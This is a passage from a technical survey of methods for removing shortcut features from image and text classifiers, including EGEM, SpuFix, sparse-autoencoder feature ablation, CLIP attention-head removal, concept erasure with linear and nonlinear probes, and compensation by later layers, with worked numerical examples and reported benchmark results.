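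To avoid tuning λ for each layer, they set a target for the average scaling factor in layer *l* of *L*:

```
target = 1 − (1 − α)(l − 1)/(L − 1)
```

With three layers and α = 0.1, the targets are 1, 0.55 and 0.1, so the first layer stays unchanged and the last shrinks the most. The experiments used 14 values of α between 1 and 0.00001.

This schedule may explain some of what remained on ISIC 2019. In both that network and the mountain-bike network, images with and without the artifact were easiest to tell apart in the early layers, which the schedule shrinks least. A user who doesn't know the artifact can't tell that another schedule would suit it better.

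The results above use a slack of 5%, and the paper recommends 1% to 5%. On most tasks, increasing the slack at first narrowed the gap between clean and poisoned accuracy or kept it small. Both accuracies then fell as the correction reached features that the network needed. The best value varied by task, even among the three carton tasks, which shared an artifact. On the digits, PCA-EGEM could have removed the shortcut with no loss of accuracy at zero slack, but at 5% it lost about 4% on both test sets.

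Lowering the slack to 1% left average poisoned accuracy about the same but reduced it on the carton tasks. The researchers suspect that some clean images in those tasks contain features resembling the watermark. Printing on a packet, for example, might activate the same directions as the watermark and so protect those directions from the correction.

### Too few images and rare features

With 25 or 50 clean images per class instead of 700, PCA-EGEM still raised poisoned accuracy in most tasks, but clean accuracy usually fell. A small sample misses some features that the network needs. If a useful feature appears in 1% of images, a random sample of 25 has a 78% chance of missing it, compared with less than 0.1% for a sample of 700.

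PCA-EGEM also has a problem with small samples. The skin-lesion network has a fully connected layer of 512 units. With 25 images for each of eight diagnoses, clean activations can vary along at most 199 directions. The other 313 have zero variance, so PCA-EGEM deletes them completely at any λ above zero.

Larger samples usually helped, but on the digits and carton-versus-envelope tasks, accuracy fell as the sample grew. A slack of 5% was already too much for both tasks. Accuracy may have fallen because a larger sample makes the correction more accurate, so the slack rule permits a stronger correction before clean accuracy drops by 5%.

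More data doesn't fully protect a rare feature. A unit with the value 2 in one clean image out of 400, and zero in the others, has a mean square of 0.01. This matches the silent unit in the earlier example, so it shrinks by the same factor of 0.09. EGEM shrinks such a unit equally whether it detects a rare symptom or a watermark, because the factor depends only on how often and how strongly the unit responds. Using only correctly classified images makes this worse, since features that matter in difficult cases will be even rarer in those images.

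Linhardt and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA portraits and applied PCA-EGEM with 200 images per class. They used only correctly classified images in which at least 75% of the heatmap's relevance fell on the region where hair usually is. The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and the corrected one did so much less. It correctly identified more blond people among men and among people with neckties or goatees. Covering the bottom of the pictures had a similar effect on these groups, which supports the idea that collars had caused the original network to miss them. However, precision tended to fall where recall rose, so the corrected network also wrongly labelled more people as blond in some groups.

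Recall dropped substantially for people wearing hats and for blurry pictures. Hair is hard to see in these images, and the original network had probably relied on weaker clues such as lipstick or heavy makeup. Few such images would have been among the 400 approved ones, so PCA-EGEM reduced the network's reliance on those clues. It is debatable whether they are shortcuts, but without them the network had little other evidence to use. Linhardt and colleagues suggest monitoring after deployment where the original and corrected networks disagree, which could reveal such a group early. This requires keeping the original network and running both.

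### Later tests and related methods

EGEM has had little independent testing. Delzer and Bender left it out of their 2026 comparison. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) cites EGEM but doesn't use it as a baseline, although two of EGEM's three authors took part in the study. Bender and colleagues judge that explanation-based corrections haven't worked as well as hoped, partly because heatmaps can't show the absence of a feature and can miss sensitivity to colour or scale. Their alternative, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no prior knowledge of the shortcut, like EGEM, but a teacher, such as a human expert, has to judge the generated images.

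The closest evidence from 2026 is on Fine-Pruning, a backdoor defence that zeroes the units least active on clean data and then fine-tunes the network. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), no pruning threshold between 10% and 90% removed the backdoor from an object detector while preserving its normal performance. The attack's success rate fell below 50% in three detectors, but only once they had largely stopped working. More pruning made attacks that hide objects more successful, as one would expect, since a failing detector misses objects anyway. Fine-Pruning and scaling units down both assume that the unwanted behaviour uses units that clean data leave idle, although a backdoor isn't a shortcut and zeroing units is cruder than scaling them.

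*TARE* (2026) found a similar dependence on sample size. The measured loss of clean accuracy from Fine-Pruning varied by about four points with the amount of clean data available, even when the network, attack and pruning rate were fixed. The part of the accuracy change due to removing the backdoor varied by no more than half a point.

Other methods also rescale features without being told what the shortcut is, but they use data that contain it. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) learns a scale and an offset for each channel that move every image's features towards an estimated unbiased mean for its class. It can therefore shrink even a highly active channel to zero if the channel's activity doesn't fit that mean.

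In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) do nearly the opposite of PCA-EGEM. They whiten the activations, which strengthens the low-variance directions that PCA-EGEM would shrink, and then fit a linear classifier. This improved robustness on standard shortcut benchmarks. The two results are compatible because the data differ. A linear classifier favours high-variance directions, which may include the shortcut when the data contain one. EGEM assumes clean data, in which the artifact never appears and its direction should have little variance. If the user's supposedly clean images do contain the artifact, PCA-EGEM may preserve the shortcut as a feature that the network needs.

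## Removing finer parts: class-score components, sparse features and attention heads

Pruning and PCA-EGEM can both change the scores of every class. If a network's units and main directions both mix the artifact with legitimate features, a correction has to remove something finer. Researchers have tried removing components of a single class's score, features learned by a separate network, and the attention heads of transformers.

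### Components of one class's score

About 15% of ImageNet's training pictures of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and classifiers trained on them often label pictures of feeders "hummingbird" even when there is no bird. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) proposed SpuFix, which reduces the feeder's contribution to the "hummingbird" score and leaves the other 999 scores unchanged.

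The last layer of a classifier computes a class score by multiplying each unit's activation by a weight, then adding up the products and a bias. SpuFix works on these products before they are added:

1. For every training image of the class, list the products, one per unit. Call this list ψ and its mean over the images ψ̄.
2. Run principal component analysis on the lists. The resulting directions *v*ₗ describe how images of the class differ from one another, for example in whether they show a feeder.
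3. For a new image, compute how much each component adds to the score:

```
αₗ = (sum of the entries of vₗ) · vₗᵀ(ψ − ψ̄)
score = mean score of the class's training images + sum over l of αₗ
```

4. For each component that a person has marked as spurious, replace αₗ with min(αₗ, 0).

Suppose there are two units with weights (2, 1) and a bias of 1. If the mean products are (2, 2), the mean score is 5. Suppose also that the feeder component is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), whose entries sum to 1.4.

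| Image | Products | α, feeder | α, other component | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee on a feeder | (4, 3) | 2.8 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Hummingbird, no feeder | (1.5, 2) | −0.42 | −0.08 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If the score for "bee" is 6, the prediction for the top image changes from "hummingbird" to "bee". The "hummingbird" score stays the same because its α is negative.

Removing α completely would be the same as applying P-ClArC to the products, with the class mean as the reference value. SpuFix removes α only when the component favours the class, which makes it conditional, like the class-conditional projection of R-ClArC.

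The class mean isn't quite the right reference, because it includes the pictures with feeders. Suppose a share *p* of the class's images contain the artifact, which raises α by Δ, and nothing else affects α. Since α averages zero over the class, images without the artifact have α = −*p*Δ and images with it have α = (1 − *p*)Δ. SpuFix lowers α to zero in the images with the artifact, which leaves a difference of *p*Δ between the two groups. So 15% of the artifact's effect remains at *p* = 0.15, and 90% remains at *p* = 0.9. An artifact that appears in every image of the class causes no variation within it, so this analysis can't find it.

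### Labelling ImageNet in 13 hours

To find spurious components, Neuhaus and colleagues used a ResNet50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. Images generated to activate such a network tend to show recognisable objects, whereas those for an ordinary network look like noise. For each component, they generated an image that raises α, much as in DORA. They then showed a person this image, the five training images with the highest α, and heatmaps. The person marked the component as spurious if all of these mainly showed something other than the class object.

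Judging ten components took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person checked the marked components, which left 322 in 233 classes.

SpuFix can reuse these labels for other ImageNet classifiers. For each marked component, it finds the direction in the new classifier's products that covaries most with α over the class's training images. This direction is a pattern CAV computed with α in place of the yes-or-no artifact label.

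For testing, the researchers collected Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 real photographs for each of 100 artifacts, none of which shows the class object. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random ImageNet picture of the class gets a higher predicted probability for that class than a random photograph of the artifact alone. A network that ignores the artifact should score close to 1.

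| Network | ImageNet accuracy, before → after | Mean AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 57.4% → 56.8% | 0.630 → 0.763 |
| ResNet101 | 82.8% → 82.8% | 0.748 → 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% → 84.8% | 0.803 → 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% → 87.1% | 0.882 → 0.907 |
| EVA-G CLIP | 89.8% → 89.8% | 0.919 → 0.925 |

SpuFix worked best on the network in which the researchers had found the components. There, the AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes. For "bookshop", whose artifact is a storefront, it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Some of the lost accuracy comes from test pictures labelled "puck" in which no puck is visible, so the original network could only have classified them correctly by using the shortcut.

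SpuFix's gains on ordinary networks are small. It raised a vision transformer's AUC from 0.850 to 0.859 without extra pretraining, while pretraining the model on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, raised it to 0.917. Some of the artifacts, such as flags and bird feeders, have their own class in the larger dataset.

The test also favours SpuFix, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs from those with the highest α, the quantity that SpuFix caps, and kept only those that at least two of four networks misclassified. As a check, they collected 30 photographs of feeders, canal buildings and American flags without using any model. The adversarially trained ResNet50 assigned 21 of them to the wrongly associated class ("hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole"), and SpuFix reduced this to 7.

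A shortcut can do harm even when the AUC is high. One uncorrected ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills. The AUC was high because it measures only how the two groups rank, and real quills usually got even higher probabilities than the handwriting.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation *x* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

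```
x = f₁(x) v₁ + f₂(x) v₂ + … + b + ε(x)
```

Each *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is its strength, which is zero for most inputs. The vector *b* is constant, and ε(*x*) is the part the dictionary doesn't reproduce. The dictionary has many more features than the layer has units, often 64 times as many, in the hope that each feature will represent one thing even where individual units don't.

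Zeroing feature *i* subtracts *f*ᵢ(*x*)*v*ᵢ from the activation, so inputs that don't activate the feature are unaffected, as with the concept vectors of Vitry and colleagues.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this to correct a classifier of professional biographies. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The classifier was a linear layer trained on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

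1. Estimate how much zeroing each feature would change the classifier's loss. Running the model once per feature would take too long, so they multiply the feature's strength by the gradient of the loss, summed over ten points between zero and the actual strength. In this case, 67 features had a large enough effect to be considered.
2. Have a person read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
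3. Zero the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain on the same biased data.

They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's gender if one reads "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. It should be 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
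|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Since the four groups are the same size, profession and gender accuracy together determine the average accuracy on the combinations seen in training and on the reversed ones. The original classifier got 99% of the male professors and female nurses right, but only 24.5% of the female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changes these averages to 92.5% and 84.5%, or 95.1% and 91.1% after retraining. Training on balanced data gives 92.4% and 93.6%. Zeroing the features without retraining was therefore about as accurate as balanced training on the combinations seen in training,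 but it was still eight points less accurate on the reversed combinations than on those.

Surprisingly, retraining helped even though gender still predicted every label. Presumably the edit had left too little information about gender for the classifier to relearn the shortcut.

The human judgements did as well as gender labels on profession accuracy. Their apparent advantage in worst-group accuracy (76.0% against 62.9%) is doubtful, because the 62.9% and the other two numbers in its row would together put another group's accuracy above 100%. Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

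Later work has mostly automated the human step of choosing which features to remove. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses either a language model as the judge or a classifier trained to predict the spurious signal. Training that classifier requires labels for the spurious signal, which SHIFT was designed to avoid. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tries removing between 1 and 200 features and keeps the number that gives the best profession accuracy on validation data. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) goes back to choosing the gender features by hand but ranks the candidates with a sparse linear classifier. It reports profession accuracies comparable to SHIFT's and sometimes slightly better.

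### Sparse features in images

Results on images have been weaker. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on each layer of a CLIP model. They zeroed the features whose mean activation on images with the spurious attribute exceeded that on images without it by at least a chosen threshold, rather than inspecting features by hand.

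On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% at the best of the 12 layers and did not improve at seven of them. Allowing accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4% raised the best result to 36.6%. On CelebA, where the task was to predict a person's sex and the shortcut was blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. These percentages are consistent with a group of 180 people, which would mean the correction fixed about six predictions. Zeroing neurons in the same way did even less, and it did not change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at any layer.

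Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse attribute such as a background is easiest to separate in early layers, before the network mixes it with other things. Many features may also have little influence on the output. In the deeper layers, turning up a feature could noticeably steer CLIP's answers for only 10% to 15% of features.

CLIP's final representation seems to separate the background better. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) decomposes the output of a CLIP model of the same size into 50 concepts without a sparse autoencoder. Removing the background concepts improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%.

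Sparse features worked much better on misleading text, such as the word "tiger" written across a picture of something else. Joseph and colleagues added text to ordinary images and selected the features that responded to it, along with others that had similar directions. They then zeroed these 495 features in the last layer. Accuracy on three benchmarks of images with misleading text rose from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. As with Shah and colleagues' digital taxi labels, artificially added text was enough to find the relevant parts of the model.

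### Attention heads in CLIP

CLIP can classify images without training on the task. It compares its representation of the image with its representations of sentences such as "An image of a waterbird" and picks the closest. Any shortcut it uses therefore comes from the images and captions it was trained on.

The vision transformer in CLIP divides an image into patches. In each layer, several attention heads gather information from the patches and add it to a running total. The layer's fully connected parts also add to this total. The final representation is the sum of these contributions, apart from a normalisation step. Researchers can remove a head's direct contribution by replacing it with its mean over many images.

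*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) found that most of the direct contribution to CLIP's image representation comes from the last four attention layers. In ViT-L, the middle of the three model sizes studied, these layers have 64 heads in total. Each head's contribution is in the same space as CLIP's sentence representations, so text can describe what the head does. The paper's algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output, projects that direction out, and repeats. For one head, the top descriptions mentioned Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. For another, they all mentioned letters of the alphabet. Many heads had no clear theme.

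The researchers read these descriptions, marked the heads that dealt with locations, and removed their direct contributions. The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds in percent. For the random control, the researchers removed ten heads, and the table shows the best of five attempts.

| Model | Worst group, original | Random heads removed | Location heads removed | Overall, original → location heads removed |
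|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 76.7 → 83.8 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 73.1 → 84.2 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

In ViT-L, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land, and it changed by at most one point where bird and background matched. But about half of the background's effect remained. The accuracy gap between landbirds on land and on water shrank from 47 to 22 points, and the gap for waterbirds shrank from 27 to 14. One reason may be that the removed heads still pass information to later layers, since the edit deletes only what they add directly to the output.

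Some of ViT-H's improvement came from predicting "landbird" more often. Accuracy on landbirds rose on both backgrounds, while accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%.

### Later tests of head removal

Two later papers repeated the experiment on ViT-L and found smaller gains. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reported that worst-group accuracy rose from 44.5% to 61.8%, and *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) reported a rise from 47.9% to 68.0%. The gains could be smaller partly because people marked different heads as location heads.

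Gentile and colleagues also tried removing only part of a head. A head uses a matrix to transform the information it gathers, and singular value decomposition splits this matrix into 64 channels, each of which reads one direction and writes another. They described every channel with a few words from a large dictionary of concepts and had a language model pick out the channels related to backgrounds. They then set the strengths of those channels to zero. This method needs no images. Compared with removing whole heads, it raised worst-group accuracy by 2.6 points to 70.6% and overall accuracy from 81.8% to 82.7%. The improvement is smaller than the differences between the three papers' results for whole heads. Removing the same number of random channels lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1% on average, so the gain depended on which channels they removed.

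Yeo and colleagues used labels for bird and background instead of reading descriptions. Among images where bird and background conflict, they compared each head's contributions when CLIP is wrong with its contributions when CLIP is right. Their full method reached 71% to 75% worst-group accuracy on all three model sizes. However, it also strengthens features of the correct class in other heads, and this helped more than removing heads did.

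Another test used CounterAnimal, which has photographs of 45 kinds of animal on common (easy) and less common (hard) backgrounds. Removing the heads chosen with TextSpan reduced accuracy on the hard photographs in all three models, from 54.8% to 52.6%, from 66.1% to 62.5% and from 72.7% to 71.4%. It also widened the gap between easy and hard photographs, which it was meant to narrow. Head removal did better on gender. In generated pictures of people at work, the accuracy gap between men and women in the ten most affected occupations fell from 74.0 to 42.2 points in ViT-B, and to 10.0 with the full method.

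### Labels, classes and side effects

| | SpuFix | Sparse features (SHIFT) | CLIP heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person judges | ten components per class | 67 features for one classifier | 64 heads for ViT-L |
| What must exist first | training images of the class | a trained autoencoder for each edited part | a model that relates images to text |
| Classes affected | one | all that use the feature | all |

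Head removal needs the least manual work because the same labels can be reused for every task that uses that CLIP model. With SHIFT, someone has to judge the features again for each classifier, because the influential features depend on the task. Automating these judgements saves time but doesn't settle which features are legitimate. Yeo and colleagues also found language models unreliable at naming spurious features.

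SpuFix is the only one of the three designed to change a single class. Neuhaus and colleagues found that water jets make classifiers predict "fireboat" for pictures of fountains. SpuFix can lower the "fireboat" score for a water jet without changing the "fountain" score. Zeroing a sparse feature for water jets would weaken the evidence for both classes.

SpuFix is also limited because it changes only one class. A skin-lesion classifier may have learned to treat a band-aid as evidence for a mole and against melanoma. SpuFix can reduce the band-aid's contribution to the "mole" score, but the melanoma score stays too low. Analysing the melanoma images wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them contains a band-aid.

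With sparse autoencoders, the main side effect depends on what happens to the reconstruction error ε. Marks and colleagues found that it accounts for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. They kept it in the model, so the edit changes only the chosen features, but any trace of gender in the error also survives. Discarding the error would remove those traces along with much else. In their test on grammar, discarding it from the main activations passed between layers severely disrupted the model.

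Removing a head deletes everything it adds directly to the output, including information that another task may need. Yeo and colleagues found that some heads represent backgrounds, while others link backgrounds to kinds of birds. Removing the heads that represent backgrounds made CLIP much worse at recognising backgrounds, while removing the linking heads harmed this ability far less. TextSpan's descriptions don't make clear which kind a head is.

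## Finding out what survives the correction

In the CLIP experiments, removing the location heads left about half of the background's effect in place. Finding out what is left after any correction takes two separate tests. The first is whether the artifact is still *recoverable*, meaning that a classifier trained on the edited activations, called a probe, can tell whether the image contained it. The second is whether the classification head still *uses* the artifact, meaning that adding it to an image changes the class scores.

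The correction is meant to stop the classifier from using the shortcut. Whether the shortcut can still be recovered also matters, because someone may later refit the head, and the new head could learn to use whatever the edit left behind.

### Recoverable and used

The artifact can be recoverable but unused. Suppose it still raises the second of two units by 5 and the head's weights are (1, 0). Any linear probe will detect the artifact, but the class score doesn't depend on it.

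The reverse can also happen. Suppose a unit is +1 for moles and −1 for melanomas on clean images, and the artifact reverses its sign. If both classes are equally common with and without the artifact, the unit is +1 in half of the artifact images and half of the clean ones. No probe of any kind can recover the artifact from this unit, yet adding the artifact changes every diagnosis. A probe trained on moles alone would detect it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem, in which a concept that linear probes could barely detect overall after erasure was not always hard to detect within each class.

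Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count between one and ten black shapes. The model has one vector, called a token, for each image patch, plus a class token used to produce the answer. They found mismatches in both directions between the tokens from which the count could be recovered and the tokens the model used. To test whether the count could be recovered, they trained linear probes to predict it from single tokens. To test whether the model used a token, they copied it from one image's run into another's and checked whether the answer changed.

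In the final layers, probes on the shape tokens were over 90% accurate, but replacing those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the shape tokens did poorly, yet copying one of these tokens from an image with two shapes into an image with one could change the answer from 1 to 2. Probes on the class token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, although replacing that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

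The last result is less surprising given that the probe had to name the exact count out of ten, while the replacement only had to shift the answer between two neighbouring counts. When only one of four shapes was left in an image, copying tokens from the full image's run into the reduced image's run never restored the count of 4.

### What an imprecise edit leaves behind

A projection along a slightly wrong direction shrinks the artifact's shift without removing it. The head may still respond to the smaller shift as strongly as before. Suppose the later layers compute

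```
output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2)
```

where *x* is the artifact's shift. This output rises until *x* reaches 0.2 and then stays flat. A shift of 1 gives an output of 0.2, and so does a shift of 0.3. An edit that removes 70% of the shift therefore removes none of its effect. Two ordinary units are enough to rebuild the signal in this way, so the length of the remaining shift is a poor guide to the remaining influence.

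Some of the artifact may also lie along directions that the projection doesn't remove. For example, if green band-aids shift the activations of two units by (3, 1) and orange ones by (3, −1), and both colours are equally common, the average shift is (3, 0). Projecting out the pattern CAV then removes the shift in unit 1, but unit 2 still moves up for green band-aids and down for orange ones. A linear probe trained on both colours together would detect nothing, because the two movements cancel. Training it on one colour at a time would reveal the remaining shift.

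Projecting along a pattern CAV leaves the activations linearly guarded on the images used to fit it, so a linear probe can't find any trace of the shortcut that remains in those activations. A filter CAV's failures are easier to notice, because a second linear probe can often find them.

### A trace that only nonlinear probes find

The cleanest example of a nonlinear trace has two units and four equally common kinds of image:

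| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Artifact | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Clean | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Clean | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the pattern CAV is zero and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. A linear probe trained with a convex loss does no better than a constant guess, but the product of the two units separates the groups perfectly.

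A head with one hidden layer can separate artifact images from clean ones by computing ReLU(*a*₁ + *a*₂) + ReLU(−*a*₁ − *a*₂), which equals 2 for both kinds of artifact image and 0 for both kinds of clean image. A linear probe can therefore detect the artifact one layer later.

Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) tried to remove such traces with kernelized erasure. A kernel measures how similar two activations are as if each had been expanded into a much longer list of features. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, for instance, the list includes products of pairs of units. The researchers ran R-LACE on these longer lists to remove one direction, then trained a small network to turn the result back into an ordinary vector.

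They tested this on word vectors, with gender as the concept. Before erasure, every probe was more than 99% accurate. The table shows their accuracy afterwards in percent, and guessing gives about 50%.

| Kernel used for erasure | Probe with the same kernel | Polynomial probe with other settings | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 97 |
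| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 98 | 97 |

Erasure against one kernel gave partial or full protection against a probe with the same kernel and settings, but almost no protection against the other two probes in the table. Combining the kernels didn't help either. A probe at chance level is therefore evidence only about that kind of probe.

The same experiment shows that a concept's effects can shrink while the concept stays recoverable. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how much closer male first names were than female ones to scientific fields, relative to artistic fields. This score fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel. The linear kernel reduced it about as much as the others did, although the neural network could still recover gender almost perfectly.

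### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, went back to a plain orthogonal projection but chose it by a stricter criterion. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps a fixed number of dimensions and looks for those in which the two groups have the same distribution, rather than just the same mean. It measures the difference between the groups with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

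```
MMD² = mean similarity within group A
     + mean similarity within group B
     − 2 × mean similarity between A and B
```

The similarity of two points is close to 1 when they are near each other and falls towards 0 with distance. In the four-point example, let *q* be the similarity between a point and its nearest neighbours in the other group. Points at opposite corners are in the same group and have similarity *q*², so MMD² is (1 − *q*)². This is above zero, so MMD² detects a difference between the groups even though their means are equal. If either unit is set to a constant, the other is +1 or −1 equally often in both groups, and MMD² drops to zero.

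The table compares LEOPARD with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, which train neural networks to do the erasing. The probes were small neural networks, and all values are accuracies in percent. LEOPARD ran after a LEACE projection, which improved its results.

| Erasure | Gender, word vectors | Gender, biographies | Profession, biographies | Dialect, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
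| FaRM | 52.7 | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| LEOPARD, strong | 51.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 57.2 |
| LEOPARD, weaker | – | 55.9 | 65.5 | – |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 50.0 |

All three methods came close to chance, but LEOPARD had to delete most of the representation. On the biographies, the strong version kept 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions and the weaker one kept 150, although removing just one dimension is enough to make gender undetectable to linear probes. On the tweets, LEOPARD did worse than the other two methods even when it kept just 15 dimensions.

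The ranking also depends on the measure. Saillenfest and Lemberger computed how much information a probe needs to learn the concept. The probe needs more when the concept is harder to extract. On the biographies, FaRM scored better by this measure, although the probe was more accurate after FaRM than after LEOPARD.

The artifact can still affect the activations even when the distributions match. In the four-point example, suppose the artifact reverses the sign of unit 2, turning (1, −1) into (1, 1) and (−1, 1) into (−1, −1). Holding either unit constant brings MMD² to zero, but only holding unit 2 constant removes the artifact's effect. With unit 1 constant, unit 2 still changes sign in every image that receives the artifact. Distinguishing the two edits requires comparing the same image with and without the artifact.

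Newer methods preserve more of the other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to compress each activation into a code that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to reconstruct the activation from the code and the concept's value. On biographies represented with BERT, profession accuracy was about 74% when the gender probe's accuracy was about 56%. With the previous best method, Obliviator, profession accuracy was 56% to 61% at the same level of erasure.

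A frozen head can't use such a code, because it only works on activations in the original form. *MANCE* (2026) raises a related problem, that an edited vector must have the original number of dimensions to be put back into a model. One could get around this by decoding every image with the value "no band-aid". Simai and colleagues use their decoder similarly to make a language model's text less toxic, but they don't test it on a classifier with a shortcut. Their guarantees also assume that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. Small departures from independence did little harm in simulations, but a dataset in which every band-aid accompanies a mole is far from independent.

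### Copies in units that remain

Pruning can fail because the network holds several copies of the same feature. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such redundancy even in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Scoring every unit and pruning all the high-scoring ones can still miss a copy if the scores are based on the intact network's output. For example, if a later unit takes the maximum of two identical watermark detectors, removing either one changes nothing, so each appears unimportant until the other is removed.

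*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a first set of components and then ranks the others by how much each one's effect has grown. In a well-studied language model circuit, this method recovered the backup components that earlier researchers had documented. Anyone pruning an image classifier can do the same by rescoring the remaining units after each round.

The best measurement of redundancy in image classifiers comes from *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026). MambaVision combines attention blocks and Mamba blocks. The researchers replaced each block's output with its average and measured accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

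| Blocks removed from the smallest model | Average loss for one block | Loss for all six together | Ratio to the sum of single losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.18 points | 3.9 points | 3.7 |
| Attention | 0.49 points | 20.6 points | 7.0 |

Across three model sizes, the loss for the whole group was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single losses. To test whether any change of the same size would have this effect, Kousar and Zia kept the size of the changes exactly the same but shuffled them among the channels. With the shuffled changes, the ratio was only 1.4 to 2.5. So the blocks were compensating for the loss of one another's specific content. Of the 66 possible pairs of blocks in the smallest model, nine did significantly more damage together than separately, and each of these pairs had two blocks of the same kind.

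These experiments removed whole blocks, not artifact detectors, so they can't show how often a watermark has backups.

### Compensation by later layers

Researchers studying language models have found that when they remove a component, later ones often seem to make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this with a toy model in which the output is

```
y = x + f(x, u)
```

Suppose a component *x* normally carries the input *u*, and a later component *f* is zero when *x* = *u* and equals *u* otherwise. Setting *x* to zero then leaves the output unchanged. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models compensated for the removal of single attention heads across the whole range of training text, although the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

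In the toy model, *f* can restore *u* only because *u* also reaches it by another route. So if a projection removed every trace of the artifact from the whole activation, and no connection bypassed the edited layer, the later layers would have nothing to rebuild the artifact from. Pruning a few units leaves many more routes open.

Compensation may not be a reaction to the removal. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the evidence. The researchers reduced the signal in these neurons step by step, then reversed it, and measured the contributions of later components. Of the 81 components they examined, 68 changed in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these worked against it. These 52 also opposed the signal in the untouched model, and weakening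 the main neurons weakened their opposition.

A correction can remove an artifact completely and still lower the score by less than the artifact's direct contribution. Suppose an artifact unit adds 5 to the score directly, and a later unit that takes it as input subtracts 3 in response. Zeroing the artifact unit removes both effects, so the score falls by 2. Someone who expected a fall of 5 might wrongly conclude that the network had rebuilt most of the artifact. If one deletes only the direct contribution, as in the CLIP experiments, the later unit still subtracts 3, so the artifact now counts against the class.

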